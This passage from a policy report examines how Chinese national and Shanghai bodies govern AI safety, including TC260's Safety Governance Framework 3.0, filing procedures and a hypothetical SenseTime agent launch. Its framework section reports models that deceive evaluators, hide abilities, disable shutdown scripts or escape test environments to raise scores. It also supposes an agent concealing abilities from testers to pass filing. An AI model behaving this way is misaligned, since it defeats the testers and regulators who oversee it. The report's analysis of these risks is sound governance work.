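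- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- Peking University
- Tsinghua University
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute

The association is not a member, and neither is any other trade body.

China did not attend when other governments' AI safety institutes first met as a network in November 2024. CnAISDA appeared three months later and said its purpose was "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with foreign institutes. DigiChina found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a formal government office. But at WAIC 2025, Huo Fupeng of the national planning agency said that CnAISDA's members had set it up with government support.

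Huo was speaking at CnAISDA's three-hour session on development and safety, the first WAIC plenary to focus on AI safety. The other speakers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Huo praised the Laboratory's 45-degree law as a leading Chinese example of thinking on AI safety. According to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), the network organised a private discussion of evaluation and standards at WAIC a year later, in July 2026.

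Membership gives the Laboratory a recognised place in conversations between governments' technical experts, which a city trade association would struggle to get, but it does not make the Laboratory a regulator. The Laboratory also has its own contacts. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the think tank IAPS, found few examples of the Laboratory's international work, but that assessment is now out of date. Researchers from the Laboratory signed the "Shanghai Consensus" of July 2025, in which Chinese and foreign scientists called for verifiable red lines on AI behaviour.

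The West Bund Dialogue, from July 2024, is a looser and mostly domestic network. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's founding document for the Dialogue lists 29 founders, with the Laboratory second after the university. Others include the government of Shanghai's Xuhui District and the Internet Society of China. The founders planned regular meetings, shared work on standards and policy tools, public education and international dialogue, but they accepted no specific safety duties.

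The association is not a founder. Some of its member companies, such as Huawei, did join, and they evidently did not need the association to represent them in a discussion of AI safety.

### How the two Shanghai bodies compare

| | The Laboratory | The association |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Builds and tests advanced models | Brings companies' experts together to write standards |
| Independence | No company members, but relies on the state and competes with developers it tests | Founded by companies, with a legal task of protecting members' interests |
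| Access to models | Its own at any stage; other developers' after release | Mostly what companies choose to provide |
| International standing | Member of CnAISDA; co-author of a framework cited abroad | Helps with WAIC; no place in CnAISDA |
| Power over companies | Can publish poor results by name | Controls who may certify against its standards |

The association has depended on companies since its beginnings. In its sponsor profile for the 2021 research conference IJCAI, it traced its origins to ten companies. One was INESA, the electronics group that had led the earlier Shanghai consortium with the same initials as the association, which makes it more likely that the association grew out of that consortium. The profile also places the association "under the guidance" of the city's economic and information commission. That phrase doesn't establish that the commission is a formal supervisor,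 but it makes this more likely.

A trade body with these roots would find it awkward to publish a member's bad safety results. The Laboratory has more freedom to do so, and it names the models it evaluates, whereas CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous. Bad publicity is a modest power, but it gives customers information they can act on.

The two Shanghai bodies appear to have few direct links. In its profile on Fudan University's website, the association claims only "academic exchanges" with the "Artificial Intelligence Laboratory", presumably this one. It does not name the Laboratory among its members, though the list is incomplete. The association helps to run WAIC, while the Laboratory co-organised the conference's 2025 plenary on scientific frontiers with Xuhui District and an academic alliance.

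The Laboratory and the association are most likely to work together on standards. The association's procedure for group standards encourages research institutes to take part, and MERICS credits the Laboratory with leading Chinese standards work on large language models. No joint standard is on record, though the Laboratory may have helped draft one of the association's existing standards.

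## How do the city and national layers meet in practice?

No public record shows a formal tie between the Shanghai association and either the national alliance or CAICT. The city and national layers meet mainly through companies that deal with both and through government offices such as the local internet regulator and the official standards committees.

### Is there a formal tie?

The association describes its partners and achievements at length in its profile on Fudan University's website, but mentions neither the alliance nor CAICT. It names no national parent body in its 2021 IJCAI profile. Nobody is known to hold office in both the association and the alliance. The association is not among the 17 original signatories of the 2024 Commitments, all of which are companies, or the members of CnAISDA, who produced the 2025 Framework.

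The association could still be an ordinary member of the alliance without either body publicizing it, and CAICT staff may have helped draft one of the association's standards. The only documented link is that the association's draft agent standard lists an alliance specification in its bibliography, which doesn't require any relationship between the two bodies.

CAICT's recent joint work has involved other partners. In October 2026, its AI institute published a guide to building datasets for AI agents with Lenovo and the alliance's data committee, according to 第一财经's *中国信通院人工智能所联合发布《面向智能体能力构建的高质量数据集建设指南（2026年）》* (2026). The Shanghai Observer reported that in July, Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization guided CAICT's East China branch in writing a trial guideline for assessing how far manufacturers have adopted AI. The same commission guides the association, so the city can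 and does go directly to CAICT for its expertise.

In its Fudan University profile, the association claims to have helped draft national standards with the "All-Standard Committee". This is probably a literal translation of 全标委, short for a national standards committee, but the association does not specify which committee or which standards. In its division of tasks, the Shanghai market regulator asks the city's AI standards committee, where the association's Zhong Junhao is secretary-general, to deepen exchanges with national committees. This is a plausible route from the association to national rule-making, but it runs through official standards bodies, not the alliance.

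### How many companies belong to both?

The association names nine members in its profile. According to the China AI Industry Alliance list, six of them signed the 2024 Commitments: Huawei, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, SenseTime and iFLYTEK. The other three, including Shanghai Electric, mainly use AI. These six were among the 17 original signatories, and the total had grown to 22 by July 2025.

At least six signatories are members of the association. Others may well be too, since the profile gives no date or membership total and the association evidently picked well-known names for it. There is also some doubt about which part of a corporate group belongs to which body. For example, Alibaba (China) Co., Ltd. is the signatory, but the association lists only "Alibaba".

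Large technology companies join many organisations, so the overlap in membership is weak evidence of any link between the two bodies. For example, SenseTime, MiniMax and StepFun also joined an AI committee that Shanghai's general chamber of commerce launched at WAIC 2025, as 莊 reported for the financial news site Anue. But shared members can still pass ideas informally between the two bodies. The people at SenseTime who answer CAICT's questions about safety may also comment on the association's drafts.

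### Following SenseTime through the layers

SenseTime is the most useful company to follow because it signed the 2024 Commitments through a Shanghai company and is a named member of the association. MiniMax, the other Shanghai signatory, is not among the named members. Suppose SenseTime wants to offer the public a new chatbot that runs on the company's own model and can carry out tasks as an agent.

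| Layer | Issuer | Binding? | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing or registration | Internet regulator, with other ministries | Yes, for services open to the public | Shanghai's internet office, and the national regulator for filing | Refusal, warnings, orders to correct problems, suspension of the service |
| Recommended national standards | State standards authorities; TC260 prepares those on cybersecurity | Not by themselves | Depends on whether a regulator or customer asks for compliance | None by themselves |
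| TC260 safety framework | TC260 | No | The company itself, outside testers and regulators, as officials describe it | None directly |
| 2024 Commitments | The alliance; CAICT drafted them | No | No independent body | Reputation, perhaps official goodwill |
| Group standards | The association | No | Assessors, if a company applies for a grade | A lower grade or none |

China's interim measures on generative AI, issued in July 2023, cover services offered to the public, and regulators run two procedures under them. A company that releases its own model goes through filing (备案). A company that builds a service on a model that has already passed filing usually needs only registration (登记) with the local internet office. SenseTime would have to file, and only filing could stop its launch. A bank that built a customer assistant on SenseTime's model would normally register. English accounts often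 call both procedures "registration".

Filing is similar to applying for a licence. According to Concordia AI, the developer tests its model against a bank of questions based on a TC260 technical document, and regulators get access to the model before release to check its performance themselves. Both the provincial-level office, in this case Shanghai's, and the national regulator must approve the filing.

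City and national authority meet most clearly here, and the association has no documented role in the process. The city seems to help applicants as well as screen them. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Shanghai Municipal Government describes Tesla's customer-service bot and Volvo's AI assistants as "Shanghai-recommended". In 2025 they became the first AI products from foreign-invested companies to win approval for launch in China.

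Shanghai's science and technology commission (上海市科委) counted 60 large models that had passed filing in its 2024 report and 137 in the 2025 edition. 新华网's *九年之约，上海“日新日异”迈向“AI之城”* (2026) gives the latest registration total, 196 services by 30 June 2026. This total is not an update of the 137, because it counts registered services rather than filed models.

### What TC260 adds

TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Some of its work becomes formal national standards, such as GB/T 45958-2025 on AI computing platforms, which took effect on 1 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued Framework for Artificial Intelligence Computing*. The "T" marks it as recommended. Its subject is similar to that of the association's cloud standard, which took effect less than three months earlier. The association's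 procedure allows this overlap, since a group standard may fill a gap in official standards, add detail to them or set a stricter requirement.

TC260 also publishes looser guidance, such as its May 2026 ethics and safety guidelines, which the World Internet Conference (2026) described as a "principle-based and reference technical document". Companies can take part in drafting directly, so the association's large members have little need for it to represent them at TC260. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and the Shanghai AI Innovation Center are all listed as drafters of TC260's January 2026 draft guide on the safe use of AI. The list does not name the association, though it ends with "etc."

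The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most important of the looser documents. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Contributors included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's data and technology centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

This was the third version in three years. The first covered flaws in AI systems and risks in their use. The second gave more attention to jobs and to the misuse of open-source models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found some of its treatment unsatisfying because the proposed remedy was only to strengthen assessment of how security flaws spread.

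TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains much more on agents and robots than earlier versions, and SenseTime's new product would fall within its scope. It lists ways an agent can go wrong: it may have too many permissions, misunderstand its goal, use a tool that an attacker has tampered with or rely on corrupted memories. The framework also covers models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse users' instructions. One passage cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, and of models that broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores.

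TC260 wants safeguards to match the level of risk, which depends on where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it operates. The framework also includes guidance for developers, deployers, operators and users, and an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

SenseTime could legally ignore all this, but doing so might be unwise. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use the framework as a benchmark when they supervise products, even though it is not mandatory.

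It is less clear how anyone would check compliance. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system of company self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, of the regulator's data and technology centre, acknowledged in the same report that China still lacks routine specialist testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards.

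The framework's principles include a role for industry self-regulation alongside government supervision and public scrutiny, which leaves room for bodies like the association. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, a separate trade body, told 央广网 that industry organisations could publish case studies, circulate information about incidents and write group standards that might later become industry or national ones. The association already compiles casebooks and writes group standards. There is no sign that it shares information about AI incidents, which would probably be more useful for safety than either.

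The two industry layers come last for SenseTime. As a signatory, the company has promised to red-team the model and disclose its limits. If the association adopts its draft agent standard, SenseTime could also choose whether to use it to grade the new product.

### Do voluntary rules prepare the law or repeat it?

On one view, China's voluntary rules are trial versions of compulsory ones, and the filing process is good evidence for this. TC260's February 2024 document on assessing generative AI was only technical guidance, but the filing tests draw on it, so SenseTime cannot ignore it in practice. Concordia AI reported that by early 2025 TC260 was adapting the document into a national standard.

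The first safety framework is a more demanding test because its proposals can now be compared with later rules. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) called for rules on visible and hidden labels for AI output, and for the registration of AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity.

Compulsory labelling rules took effect in September 2025. But the internet regulator had published a draft in the same month as the framework, so TC260's framework probably reflected a decision already under way. The registration proposal matters more for advanced AI, and it is not known to have become law. Filing still depends on whether the public can use a service, so a very capable model that SenseTime kept for internal use would not need to be filed.

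The framework may also substitute for law. The newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates. This fits the 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law, which mentions AI but creates no new binding obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

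The rehearsal view is therefore partly right about TC260, which works closely with the regulator. It is weaker for the alliance, because it is unclear whether the alliance's 2019 pledge influenced later rules. There is no evidence yet that it holds for the association, since none of the association's group standards is known to have become a national or industry standard.

The rival view, that voluntary rules mostly repeat existing duties, is largely true of data and content. The law already requires SenseTime to protect personal information and secure its networks, so its promises to encrypt users' files and control access to them add little. Filing likewise covers prohibited content and discrimination.

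This is much less true of dangerous behaviour by the model itself. The TC260 document behind the filing tests mentions long-term risks such as deception and self-replication, but Concordia AI found that it focuses on domestic concerns such as content that violates "core socialist values". Framework 3.0 and the association's draft agent standard deal more directly with what an agent might do by itself, so the voluntary layers add the most on the risks where outside checking is weakest. A SenseTime agent that concealed its abilities from testers could perhaps pass filing if it answered the content questions well. SenseTime would then have fallen short only of documents that nobody can punish it for ignoring.

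### A comparison with the science societies

In April 2026, 16 science and technology societies issued a joint initiative on global AI governance. They included the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, the China Computer Federation and a few international bodies. The China Association for Science and Technology, the state-backed umbrella body for such societies, organised the drafting, so the initiative was no more independent of the state than the alliance's pledge.

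The societies were more direct about extreme risks than the companies that signed the 2024 Commitments. In their initiative, they list loss of control, self-replication and "autonomous escape" as potential systemic risks, and call for work on early warning. They also support an international institution to govern AI within the United Nations framework. A learned society gives up little by taking these positions, because it has no product to delay.

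The initiative also has no reporting duty or penalty, and it is addressed to researchers, so it would not directly affect SenseTime's launch. But the societies have some influence over how scientists work. They propose stronger ethics reviews of research and stricter ethical checks in academic publishing, where journals can reject papers.
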